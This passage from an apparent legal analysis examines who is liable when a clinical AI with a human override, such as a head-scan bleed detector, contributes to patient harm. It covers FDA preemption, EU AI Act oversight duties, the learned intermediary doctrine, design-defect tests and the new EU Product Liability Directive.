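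In the head-scan example, if the AI was cleared through 510(k), the patient can generally argue that it should have deferred poor-quality scans or used a lower cutoff. If it had premarket approval for a design without those features, a court would probably dismiss the same argument before trial.

This preemption rule covers only devices, so manufacturers of exempt software remain open to state-law claims. They usually lose little protection by avoiding FDA regulation, since 510(k) clearance would not have blocked most of those claims. A company that relies on the FDA's enforcement policy for single recommendations is also exposed to such claims, because the agency has never approved its design.

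### The EU's list of what an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national representatives, says in a joint FAQ (MDCG, 2025) that a medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. That covers devices in class IIa and above, which includes most diagnostic software. A head-scan AI that a hospital builds for its own use under the in-house rules falls outside the category.

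Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies them to the head-scan example.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean for a head-scan AI |
|---|---|
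| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The radiologist knows that the AI misses more bleeds on thick slices |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes cases in which the AI wrongly reported "no bleed" |
| Interpret the output correctly | The radiologist knows what a 60% confidence score means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The radiologist can report a bleed that the AI did not find |
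| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The hospital can switch off the AI and return its scans to the ordinary queue |

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, reads Article 14 as requiring a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. That ability is hard to inspect. A regulator can check that a hospital appointed and trained an overseer, but those records don't show whether the overseer would notice a bleed the system missed.

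### Who owes what

Under the AI Act, the manufacturer is the "provider" and the organisation using the system is the "deployer", which is the hospital in the head-scan example. MDCG warns against confusing the deployer with the "user" in device law, meaning the radiologist or other person who operates the device. Most of the Act's duties on the hospital's side therefore fall on the hospital itself rather than on the radiologist.

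The manufacturer must identify the oversight measures before sale. It can build them into the product, leave them for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For example, it could program the AI to decline thick-slice scans, or tell the hospital to have a radiologist check them with extra care. Article 14 doesn't rank these options, but EU device law requires manufacturers to try safe design before they rely on instructions.

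The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the AI as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for an injured patient, who might not consult a lawyer until a year after the scan.

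Neither article mentions time. "Support" could arguably include enough time to read each scan, but Article 26 also leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. The FDA treats lack of time as a reason to regulate software, while a European hospital could appoint a qualified overseer and still set reading targets that leave too little time for a meaningful override.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify a similar mismatch. The manufacturer must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the hospital, where workload and other local conditions contribute to it. They also doubt that awareness is enough, and expect breaches to be hard to prove because many decisions have no clear right answer to measure errors against. They suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work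 with AI and hold both manufacturers and deployers accountable.

Automation bias is also the only psychological bias the Act names. It describes the missed bleed, where the radiologist trusts the AI too much, but not the wrong override, where the radiologist trusts it too little. In that second case, the patient would have to rely on the general requirement that overseers can understand and interpret the output.

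### How the AI Act meets device law, and when it applies

The AI Act will apply alongside the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. Device law already requires evidence of safety and performance, but according to the MDCG, it doesn't explicitly address AI-specific risks. A manufacturer can meet both laws with one set of technical documents.

Diagnostic AI was due to come under Article 14 of the AI Act in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people equally well, and may then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including those in Article 14.

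A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a head-scan AI before the 2028 date can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, which could matter to public hospitals. The exemption gives manufacturers some reason to delay redesigning a poor override screen, because a significant change would bring the whole product under the Act.

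### A duty on the clinician in Texas

Some US states regulate the clinician who uses the AI. Texas's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence and no other law forbids the use. They must review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients that they use AI.

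The bill first introduced in the Texas Legislature was stricter and would have required practitioners to check all information from the AI for accuracy before entering it in the patient's record. The enacted duty covers an AI-written draft radiology report, but it is less clear whether a "no bleed" label on a worklist counts as a record.

The state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each knowing one, and the licensing agency can discipline a practitioner after three violations. The AI section doesn't require the manufacturer to make review feasible or the hospital to allow time for it. The Act doesn't expressly let patients sue, though a patient's lawyer could try to use a radiologist's failure to review a report as evidence of negligence.

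### Compliance as evidence

When preemption does not apply, complying with regulations helps a manufacturer's defense but is rarely enough to win the case. Under the 1998 Restatement, a jury deciding whether a design was defective may consider compliance with a safety regulation but can still find a defect. A product that violates such a regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addressed. Some states give manufacturers more protection. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard governing the risk, and the patient must rebut that presumption.

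The weight of the evidence also depends on what the regulator examined. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to keep evidence of 510(k) clearance from the jury in a pelvic mesh case, because clearance had little bearing on the mesh's safety and could have misled jurors. Exempt status is even weaker evidence, because the FDA may never have looked at the product. The label might help the manufacturer show that it told clinicians to use their own judgment, but an advertisement promising that they can skip checking would undermine that defence.

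In the EU, a certificate under the AI Act will be evidence that a radiologist could override the result, but not that the hospital left enough time to do so. A breach of Article 14, which requires human oversight, could help an injured patient's claim more, because the new Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

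Compliance documents can also help a patient who sues the manufacturer. If the risk file records that the company considered automatically rejecting thick-slice scans but chose a warning instead, the patient's lawyer can use the file to show that the company knew of the danger and had another option.

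## The view that override moves responsibility to the clinician

A manufacturer can reply that the clinician made the decision, even if its own files show that it knew of a danger. Its lawyers can argue that it trained a model on thousands of other people's records and never met the patient. The clinician can examine the patient or ring the ward, and may know that the patient takes blood thinners or fell down a flight of stairs. The law expects the clinician to use independent judgment with or without software. On this view, the manufacturer supplies one piece of information among many, and the override button only confirms that the clinician was already the one making the decision.

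If software companies took over part of the duty to the patient, clinicians might owe correspondingly less. On policy grounds, Prictor thinks it would be inappropriate to create an area of practice in which doctors need not take reasonable care.

Many clinicians accept the responsibility. *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, a Singapore study of software that recommends antibiotics, reports that 22 participants (73%) said liability falls on the doctor as the final decision maker. "You can't blame a machine," one of them said. Abràmoff and colleagues would also leave clinicians liable for assistive AI, provided the clinicians can evaluate its output independently, according to the review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (2023).

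Manufacturers often write the same position into their licence terms, but an injured patient has not signed them. An American manufacturer sued by a patient relies mainly on the learned intermediary doctrine and on the rules of causation.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

The maker of a dangerous product must ordinarily warn the person who will use it. For prescription drugs, American courts instead require the manufacturer to warn the doctor, who decides what to tell the patient. *Using the Learned Intermediary Doctrine at Each Stage of the Litigation* (Rybicki and Sacks, 2025), a guide for defence lawyers, traces the term "learned intermediary" to a federal appeals court's 1966 decision in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*. Nearly every state now recognises the doctrine.

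Judge Wisdom gave the classic justification in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, and the prescribing doctor knows both the drug and the patient. The doctor can therefore make "an individualized medical judgment" about whether the benefit is worth the risk. Courts have also worried that patients who receive the technical information directly might refuse a treatment they need.

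The same reasons apply when a surgeon chooses an implant, and courts have extended the doctrine to many medical devices. It fits a head-scan AI slightly less well, because the hospital buys the AI and no doctor prescribes it. The wording of a 2003 Alabama decision, *Morguson v. 3M*, would help the manufacturer. Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*, a survey of state law, quotes the ruling that the duty was to warn "the physicians and perfusionists" who used the device. (Perfusionists run heart-lung machines.) A radiologist who uses an AI would fit that description.

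The warning has to be adequate. Justice Groban set out the California rules in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy. The manufacturer must warn doctors of any risk that is more than negligible and not generally known to the medical community, but it need not mention speculative risks. If the manufacturer warns the doctor adequately and the doctor tells the patient nothing, the patient has a claim against the doctor only. If the warning is inadequate, the patient can sue the manufacturer for negligence or under strict liability.

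A warning in the manual that "this software may miss some bleeds" probably adds little protection under these rules, because every radiologist already knows that. A warning should cover the Annalise software's worse performance on thick slices, because a radiologist could not guess it.

The patient must also prove that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. Rybicki and Sacks list three kinds of testimony from the doctor that have defeated this proof, depending on the state: that the doctor did not read the label, already knew of the risk, or would have used the product anyway. Oddly, the first means that a manufacturer that left out a warning is less likely to be held liable if the doctor never reads warnings.

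California law is more favorable to patients on the third point. Michelle Himes alleged that electroconvulsive therapy had caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that the manufacturer had not warned her doctor of the risk. Although the doctor would still have recommended the treatment, the court held that Himes could prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused. This rule would rarely help a patient with a head injury, because nobody is likely to ask that patient whether an AI may check the scan.

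The doctrine can end a claim very early. Hudson, who writes for defence lawyers, describes *McCrackin v. Rex Medical*, a 2026 federal case in which the judge applied Alabama's version of the doctrine and dismissed the warning claims based on the complaint alone.

### Why design claims survive

A good warning to the doctor doesn't by itself defeat a claim that the product should have been designed differently. If the manufacturer warned every radiologist about thick-slice scans, a patient could no longer claim that the warning was inadequate, but could still argue that the software should have declined those scans. The manufacturer could cite its warning as evidence that the product was reasonably safe when used by trained radiologists, but the jury may disagree.

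Groban states that the doctrine defines the scope of the duty to warn and does not make the manufacturer immune from its general duty of care. A manufacturer that points to the clinician to defeat a design claim must therefore argue causation.

### When a clinician's decision breaks the chain

A manufacturer can accept for the sake of argument that its product was defective and still deny that the defect caused the injury. American lawyers call a later event that takes over as the legal cause a superseding cause. In Australia and England, the term is *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. The clinician's decision qualifies only if it is largely independent of the defect; coming last or being careless is not enough. A court is unlikely to consider the decision independent if it is the sort of mistake the defect made likely.

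*Wyeth v. Levine*, a drug case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2009, shows that a claim can survive serious clinical error. According to a law-firm analysis also titled *Wyeth v. Levine* (Ellison and Martin, 2009), a physician assistant tried to inject an anti-nausea drug directly into Diana Levine's vein. The drug entered an artery instead, and she lost her forearm to gangrene. The assistant had exceeded the dose on the label and continued when Levine complained of pain, which the label described as a warning sign.

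Levine settled with the clinic and then sued the manufacturer. The label warned of gangrene, but Levine argued that it should have told clinicians to use a drip instead. The jury awarded $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for the settlement. The court found that the inadequate label was a legal cause of the injury despite the assistant's actions. The Supreme Court let the judgment stand, although the dispute there was about federal preemption. Justice Alito, dissenting, counted at least six warnings about the injection method.

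A better label would have made the assistant's mistake less likely, so the mistake did little to excuse the label. Prictor finds the same reasoning in the Australian case *March v Stramare*. Chief Justice Mason wrote that it makes no sense to treat someone's later negligence as breaking the chain of causation when the defendant "has generated the very risk" of that negligence and the injury follows in the ordinary course of things.

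An older argument draws on *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case that established a manufacturer's duty to consumers. Under that duty, a manufacturer may escape liability if someone could have examined the product before it reached the consumer. But Prictor explains that an opportunity to examine it is not enough, because the manufacturer must reasonably have expected the examination to be an adequate safeguard. An override button by itself provides only an opportunity, and evidence of automation bias makes it harder to claim that clinicians could be expected to catch the errors.

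### Prictor's analysis of flawed software

Prictor applies these rules to the hypothetical patient who dies after a faulty prescribing system recommends a second beta blocker. Relying on Australian law and some British authority, Prictor concludes that the clinician would probably lose. A court would weigh the likelihood of such a fault and the harm it could do against the burden of checking the medication record, which is small. The clinician could call respected colleagues to testify that relying on the software is accepted practice, but Prictor doubts that any would defend relying on it completely.

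A negligence claim against the developer would probably fail because the developer's relationship with the patient is not close enough to create a duty of care. Prictor reasons that alerts clinicians can dismiss weigh against a duty, whereas a duty would be easier to establish if the software forced them to follow its guidance. Smith and Fotheringham, two British scholars whom Prictor cites, argue that the software does create a close enough relationship by processing the patient's data.

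Australian consumer law gives the patient another basis for a claim. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by goods with a safety defect, and the patient doesn't have to establish a duty of care. Prictor puts most of the responsibility on the clinician but thinks such a claim against the manufacturer could succeed if the patient's estate can prove causation.

This result requires clinicians to guard against a system installed to help them, and Prictor calls for a fairer allocation of liability. The article's conclusions are predictions, because when it was published there were apparently no reported Australian cases on the duty that software developers owe to users.

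### The missed bleed and the wrong override

Suppose the scan in the missed-bleed case had thick slices. If the manufacturer had clearly told the radiologists that the AI misses more bleeds on such scans, the patient's warning claim probably fails. Without a clear warning, the claim depends heavily on the radiologist's testimony. Saying that a warning would have led them to read the scan more slowly helps the patient's case against the manufacturer. If they say instead that they read every scan in full, whatever the AI reports, that helps the manufacturer, because a warning would have changed nothing. The radiologist is probably a defendant too, and may not want to say they would have read more slowly if that amounts to admitting that the actual reading was too quick.

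The manufacturer would do worse if it argued that the radiologist's acceptance of the AI's result broke the chain of causation. Hospitals buy an AI so that its results will influence what radiologists do, and a radiologist who gives a false "no bleed" too much weight has made a mistake that such a result makes more likely. The manufacturer would have a better argument if the radiologist had run adult software on a child's scan against the instructions, or had seen the blood and forgotten to tell the emergency doctor. Otherwise, the radiologist's carelessness is more likely to reduce the manufacturer's share of the loss than to end the claim.

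In the wrong-override case, a better warning about missed bleeds would have been irrelevant, and one about false alarms might have made the radiologist even quicker to dismiss the flag. David Simon, a law professor, told Medical Economics (2025) that the AI cases involving doctors will be those where "the device functions properly" but the doctor's use departs from the standard of care. The wrong-override case fits that description, unless the patient can show that the number of false alarms was a defect.

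### An intermediary who cannot evaluate the output

The learned intermediary doctrine depends on someone who can use a general warning to make a judgment about one patient, and with an opaque system there may be no such person. A doctor who learns that a drug harms people with weak kidneys can test a patient's kidneys, but a radiologist who learns that an AI misses 7 bleeds in 100 doesn't learn which ones it misses.

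The objection is particularly serious for language models. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) points out that a model can invent a fluent chain of evidence, and that under realistic working conditions the clinician is less able than the developer to detect this. The doctrine assumes the opposite. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, expects more injured patients to go without just compensation if courts rely on physicians' expertise and the FDA's review.

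Manufacturers can fairly reply that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and that a radiologist can look for blood on a head scan without knowing the AI's reasoning. This reply works for the head scan if the radiologist has time to read it, but not for a risk score calculated from records the doctor cannot open.

*Reyes* suggests that a court might not apply the learned intermediary doctrine when the intermediary's judgment is missing. Eight-month-old Anita Reyes developed polio about two weeks after receiving Wyeth's live vaccine at a Texas public clinic in 1970. No doctor was present. The nurse had read the package insert, but the clinic's nurses did not pass its warnings on to families. Wyeth argued that warning the health authorities was enough. Judge Wisdom accepted the doctrine in general but refused to apply it because Wyeth had reason to know that such clinics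 gave the vaccine in "assembly line" fashion, often without the time or staff for individual judgments. The court upheld the family's $200,000 verdict.

A patient's lawyer could compare that clinic to a reading room where radiologists have seconds for each "no bleed" scan, especially if the manufacturer had advertised the speed. The comparison is imperfect because the reading room has a qualified radiologist. The remedy also fits poorly, since Wyeth should have made sure a warning reached the family, but a warning is of little use to someone arriving in an emergency department with a head injury. If neither the radiologist nor the patient could have used a warning, the patient's complaint is really about the design.

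### Bypassing the clinician

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, compare AI that advises clinicians with AI that advises patients directly. In one study they cite, ChatGPT reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart and blood-pressure drug, although together they can cause dangerously low blood pressure. If a prescribing tool in the hospital's records system made that error, a doctor would stand between the tool and the patient, and the learned intermediary doctrine might still protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims. The reason for that protection no longer applies when a chatbot advises the patient directly, and Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled which legal theory would then govern the developer's liability.

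They also expect direct advice to create work for clinicians. If courts decide that doctors should foresee chatbot advice, a doctor who never asks about it may fall below the standard of care. The clinician could then be liable for missing the errors of an AI that neither they nor the hospital chose.

Defence lawyers have for some years warned manufacturers about bypassing clinicians. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* (2020) gives the example of software that picks out normal images which no physician then reviews, and says the company selling it might lose the learned intermediary defence or even become liable for malpractice. The firm advises manufacturers to make clear in their warnings, instructions and marketing that a physician should review every AI decision. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), written for drug manufacturers, suggests that AI working alongside a doctor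 could strengthen the learned intermediary doctrine, but finds it less clear how the doctrine applies when AI advises patients directly.

A disclaimer may not be enough to keep the defence. Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, considers causation perhaps the best defence for makers of consumer health tools, but notes that courts have been sceptical of blaming users for misuse when a product's design encourages reliance that its terms forbid. Prictor argues similarly that the more a developer of clinical software intends people to rely on it, the more likely a court is to find a duty of care. A manufacturer that follows Crowell & Moring's advice has to tell hospitals that a physician must review every scan, so it gives up much of the time saving it would like to advertise.

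## The view that the manufacturer stays liable for a defective design

A company that sells a head-scan AI can tell hospitals that a physician must review every scan, but it can also foresee that tired radiologists will sometimes glance at a scan marked "no bleed" and move on. Lawyers who favour manufacturer liability argue that the company has to design for this behaviour, much as a carmaker has to design for collisions even though crashing is not a car's intended use. The radiologist may also be negligent, but the injury then has two causes, and the radiologist's carelessness does little to excuse a design that made carelessness more dangerous than it needed to be.

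American courts developed this reasoning in cases about factory machines. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), an unguarded punch press crushed a young worker's hand. The manufacturer argued that buyers usually fitted their own safety devices and that the worker had been careless. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected both arguments and sent the case back for trial. It held that a manufacturer that could feasibly have fitted a guard could not rely on someone else to do it, and that the worker's carelessness was no defence because guards are meant to protect workers from their own carelessness. The patient with a head injury is in a better position than that worker because the patient did nothing careless.

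The law on warnings has moved in the same direction. The commentary to the 1965 Restatement let a seller assume that users would read and heed its warnings. The commentary to the 1998 version rejects that approach. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a danger out, it may not leave a significant part of the danger in place and warn about it instead. Device engineers also rank design changes above warnings, and the same objection applies to a manufacturer that relies on an override button.

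### The American tests for a design defect

Under the consumer expectations test, one of the two main tests courts use, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, consider decision support too complex for this test, which works only when jurors can understand the danger without expert witnesses. Few jurors have any expectation of how many bleeds an AI should miss. A court might still apply the test to a crude failure, such as a screen that shows "no bleed" for a scan the software never finished analysing.

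Courts would more likely apply the risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the danger of the design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. The patient usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed when the manufacturer sold the product. California's rule for ordinary product cases is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

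The result of this test depends heavily on how well clinicians use the override. Take the hypothetical AI that misses 10 bleeds in 1,000 scans, where deferring the 150 least certain scans would send 7 of the misses to a full human read and add five hours of reading. Suppose radiologists find 90% of these bleeds when they read a scan in full. If they also catch 80% of the AI's wrong "no bleed" results in ordinary use, deferral raises the number found among those 7 from 5.6 to 6.3, and each extra bleed found takes about seven hours of reading. If they catch only 40%, deferral raises the number from 2.8 to 6.3, and each extra bleed takes less than an hour and a half. The alternative design therefore looks more reasonable when radiologists using the override catch fewer of the AI's errors. A manufacturer that defends its design by pointing to the override invites the patient's lawyer to bring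 evidence of how radiologists actually use it.

The patient must also show that the alternative would have prevented this injury, which may be harder. Deferral would not have helped most of the patients whose bleeds the Siemens prototype missed, because the prototype was wrong about their scans with high confidence. A patient could propose a broader alternative, such as hiding every result until the radiologist has recorded a reading. That design would also apply to the high-confidence errors, but a jury might find it unreasonable because it saves hospitals little time.

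A special rule in the 1998 Restatement would defeat most of these claims. It treats the design of a prescription drug or device as defective only if reasonable clinicians who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it for any class of patients. An AI that does badly on thick slices but well on thin ones would easily meet that standard. Few courts have adopted the rule, and it fits poorly with software that a hospital runs on every scan without a prescription.

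### How a fail-safe can help or hurt the manufacturer

A fail-safe prevents injuries, and with them lawsuits. In the lawsuits that remain, the manufacturer can show that it recognised a risk and dealt with it, and the patient's expert has to propose a better design than one that already has a safeguard. If the AI deferred a scan to a radiologist, who then missed the bleed in a full read, the patient has a weak case against the manufacturer.

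When a fail-safe itself fails, the patient's case is easier to make than usual because the manufacturer's own specification describes the safer product. Suppose the software is meant to decline thick-slice scans and does so by reading the slice thickness from the file. A scanner upgrade changes the format of that entry, the software treats the missing value as "thin", and it reports "no bleed" on a thick-slice scan. The radiologists have stopped checking slice thickness because they were told the software does it, so their patient may be worse off than if the check had never existed. If a court accepts that the software departed from its intended design, it could find a manufacturing defect, for which the patient needs no alternative design and the manufacturer's care is no defence. More likely, it would find a design defect, because every copy has the same fault.

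A competitor's fail-safe can also help the patient's case, because a manufacturer will struggle to argue that a feature was impossible or unaffordable when a rival was selling it. An expert could cite Vara MG's safety net for mammograms as proof that the approach works in practice, but would still have to explain why it would work for head scans. The manufacturer's own earlier product can serve the same purpose. The Therac-20's interlocks were good evidence that the Therac-25 could have had them.

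Manufacturers might hesitate to improve a product if each improvement became evidence against the old version. To reduce that worry, American federal courts generally don't let a patient use a safety measure that the manufacturer took after the injury as evidence that the earlier design was defective. If the manufacturer disputes that the measure was feasible, however, the judge may let the jury hear about it.

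Usage logs can be evidence of what the manufacturer knew. Suppose a company collects data from its customers and finds that radiologists reverse one in 2,000 "no bleed" results, although its own tests suggest that about one in 100 is wrong. The company then has a fairly direct measurement of how badly the override is working. It can no longer say that it reasonably expected radiologists to catch the errors, and if it keeps selling the same design, a patient could argue that it should have warned hospitals or changed the software. In an extreme case, the patient might seek punitive damages, which American juries can award to punish a defendant for consciously disregarding a danger.

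A manufacturer could choose not to log overrides, but it would then lose its best evidence that a particular radiologist saw a warning and ignored it. How courts will treat override logs from clinical AI is largely untested.

### FDA regulation as a sign that software is a product

All of these claims depend on software counting as a product. If a court treats it as a service, the patient has to prove negligence. American courts have begun to address this question in cases about hospital software, such as *Lowe v. Cerner*.

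Evans and Pasquale argue that FDA regulation makes software more likely to count as a product. The FDA's governing statute gives it authority over categories of products, including drugs and devices, while the states regulate medical services. So when the agency regulates software as a device, it classifies that software as a product. A state court that disagreed would in effect be ruling that the FDA had exceeded its powers, a question that belongs in federal court. Evans and Pasquale also expect judges to defer to the agency's technical expertise.

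The argument is persuasive but has weakened a little since it was made. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes, and what counts as a "device" is partly a question of statutory meaning. States can also define "product" in their own way for injury claims. Still, a manufacturer that has told the FDA its software is a medical device will find it awkward to tell a jury that it only provides a service.

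For the head-scan AI, the argument clearly favours the patient, because software that analyses images is always a device. By contrast, software that clinicians can independently review escapes FDA regulation, and its manufacturer can then argue that it supplies information or a service rather than a product. The clinician's ability to check and reject the output could therefore spare the manufacturer regulation and also weaken the case for treating the software as a product that can be defective.

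Evans and Pasquale suggest that if a company avoided regulation by saying that doctors could review the basis for its software's recommendations, then reviewability was part of the intended design. The patient's lawyer could ask the doctor to explain in court how the software reached its answer. If the doctor couldn't, the software would have departed from its design and would have a manufacturing defect. Manufacturers that promise a meaningful override and don't deliver it could then be liable. But in manufacturing defect cases, courts normally look for a copy that is flawed when others aren't, and here every copy would be equally opaque. A doctor might also be unable to explain the answer because they never opened the software's explanation.

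Their other proposal concerns training data. If a manufacturer trained its AI on too few scans from elderly patients, a better dataset is the alternative design, and the jury decides whether it was reasonable given the cost, delay and availability of the data. The court then doesn't have to find that information itself is defective, which judges dislike doing. One court did so in *Aetna Casualty and Surety v. Jeppesen* (1981), a case about an aircraft crash. The numbers on the pilot's approach chart were correct, but two drawings of the same size used very different scales. Evans and Pasquale note that the decision is considered anomalous. It is still relevant to override design because the court found the display defective even though a trained professional had every figure needed to avoid the mistake.

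### The EU Product Liability Directive

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. Information is not a product, and the directive does not cover free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. So is an organisation that develops one for its own use, which probably includes a hospital that builds its own head-scan AI, even though such a system can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category.

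The judge decides how much safety a person is entitled to expect by considering the public at large, not the particular patient's hopes or the radiologist's familiarity with the software. A product is also defective if it lacks the safety required by law. The European Union explains in the recitals, which help courts interpret the articles, that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", and the example given is someone who loses concentration while operating a machine. A radiologist who only glances at the two-hundredth scan of a shift is in a similar position.

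Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and the recitals mention smoke alarms as an example. A patient could compare the head-scan AI to a smoke alarm that didn't sound, but the comparison is imperfect, because no one is entitled to expect an AI to find every bleed and a radiologist reads the scan anyway. The comparison fits a fail-safe better, because preventing damage is its only purpose. A court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists, so in Europe a competitor's deferral function is useful evidence but can't prove a defect on its own.

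These rules count against the manufacturer in the thick-slice version of the missed bleed. It knew the software missed more bleeds on thick-slice scans and could have made the software decline them, but it relied on a sentence in the manual instead.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Patients in many European countries have had little access to a company's internal records before trial. Under Article 9, a patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The manufacturer may have to compile a new document, such as a table of missed bleeds by slice thickness.

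The directive requires the parties to a case to disclose evidence, but leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the manufacturer and the hospital holds the log of what appeared on the radiologist's screen, the patient will need another way to get it, and the hospital may have deleted it after six months.

Article 10 eases the patient's burden of proof with several presumptions, which the manufacturer can rebut:

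| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as ordered | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever the patient has shown to be likely, or both |

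The recitals apply the rule on breached safety requirements to products that lack legally required logging functions, so a manufacturer subject to such a requirement can't protect itself by recording nothing. They also list machine learning and innovative medical devices as sources of excessive difficulty in proving a claim. The patient has to argue that proof is too difficult but does not have to explain how the AI works.

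The presumption of causation matters for the override argument. It applies here because a defect that hides bleeds can be expected to leave bleeding untreated. If the manufacturer claims that the radiologist would have missed the bleed anyway, it has to produce evidence, perhaps a log showing that the radiologist finished reading before the AI's result arrived.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, but not if the defect lies in software or updates still under its control. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but that would be hard to argue about automation bias, which researchers have documented for decades.

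### National laws and the missing companion directive

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. As first published, it covered products marketed after that date, and the 1985 directive covered products marketed before it, so neither covered a product launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 extended the new rules to all products marketed after 8 December. An AI that hospitals were already using stays under the old rules, although a later update that substantially modifies it would probably bring it under the new ones.

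Many countries are late in writing the directive into national law. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and a coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the law had passed that week. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December. A patient in a late country will probably have to sue a private manufacturer under the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

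National laws will also differ, although the directive is supposed to make them uniform. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland will not let manufacturers use the undiscoverable-defect defence. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts of the presumption about difficult proof, which could make it easier for patients to use. It isn't clear that the directive allows this change. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defence lawyers, expect claimants to look for the most favourable country to sue in.

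In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, including claims against organisations that use AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Without such rules, patients have new help in suing the manufacturer over a defect but must use ordinary national law to show that the hospital or radiologist was at fault, which gives them a reason to sue the manufacturer first.

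### When a hospital becomes the manufacturer

A hospital can take on a manufacturer's liability by changing the product. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

Ampovska, in *From user to manufacturer*, gives a hypothetical example. A hospital buys an AI that detects lung nodules on CT scans. Most of its patients are elderly and at high risk, so its radiology department retrains the AI on 5,000 local scans. Six months later the AI misses a nodule in a 72-year-old, whose cancer then progresses. Ampovska concludes that the hospital is now the manufacturer, because the original risk assessment did not foresee the retraining and the retraining increased the risk. The hospital could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it hadn't changed, but in this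 example the retraining introduced the defect.

The example assumes that retraining caused the AI to miss the nodule, which would be the hardest point to establish in a real case. The hospital retrained the AI to read scans like this patient's more accurately, and may well have succeeded. The original version might have missed the same nodule. If so, the original manufacturer could still be liable, and it and the hospital would argue over whose version was responsible.

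Ampovska distinguishes modification from off-label use. A radiologist who runs adult software on a child's scan has not changed the software, so any claim against the radiologist is an ordinary negligence claim. But in her conclusion, she also counts integrating a system into clinical workflows in ways that "alter its safety baseline" as modification. Read broadly, that could cover a hospital that only shortens its reading times, which hardly seems to transform the product, as she requires elsewhere. The Commission had not issued its guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act by July 2026. In Germany, an industry group asked legislators to count only significant changes in risk, so that small software adjustments would not turn customers into manufacturers.

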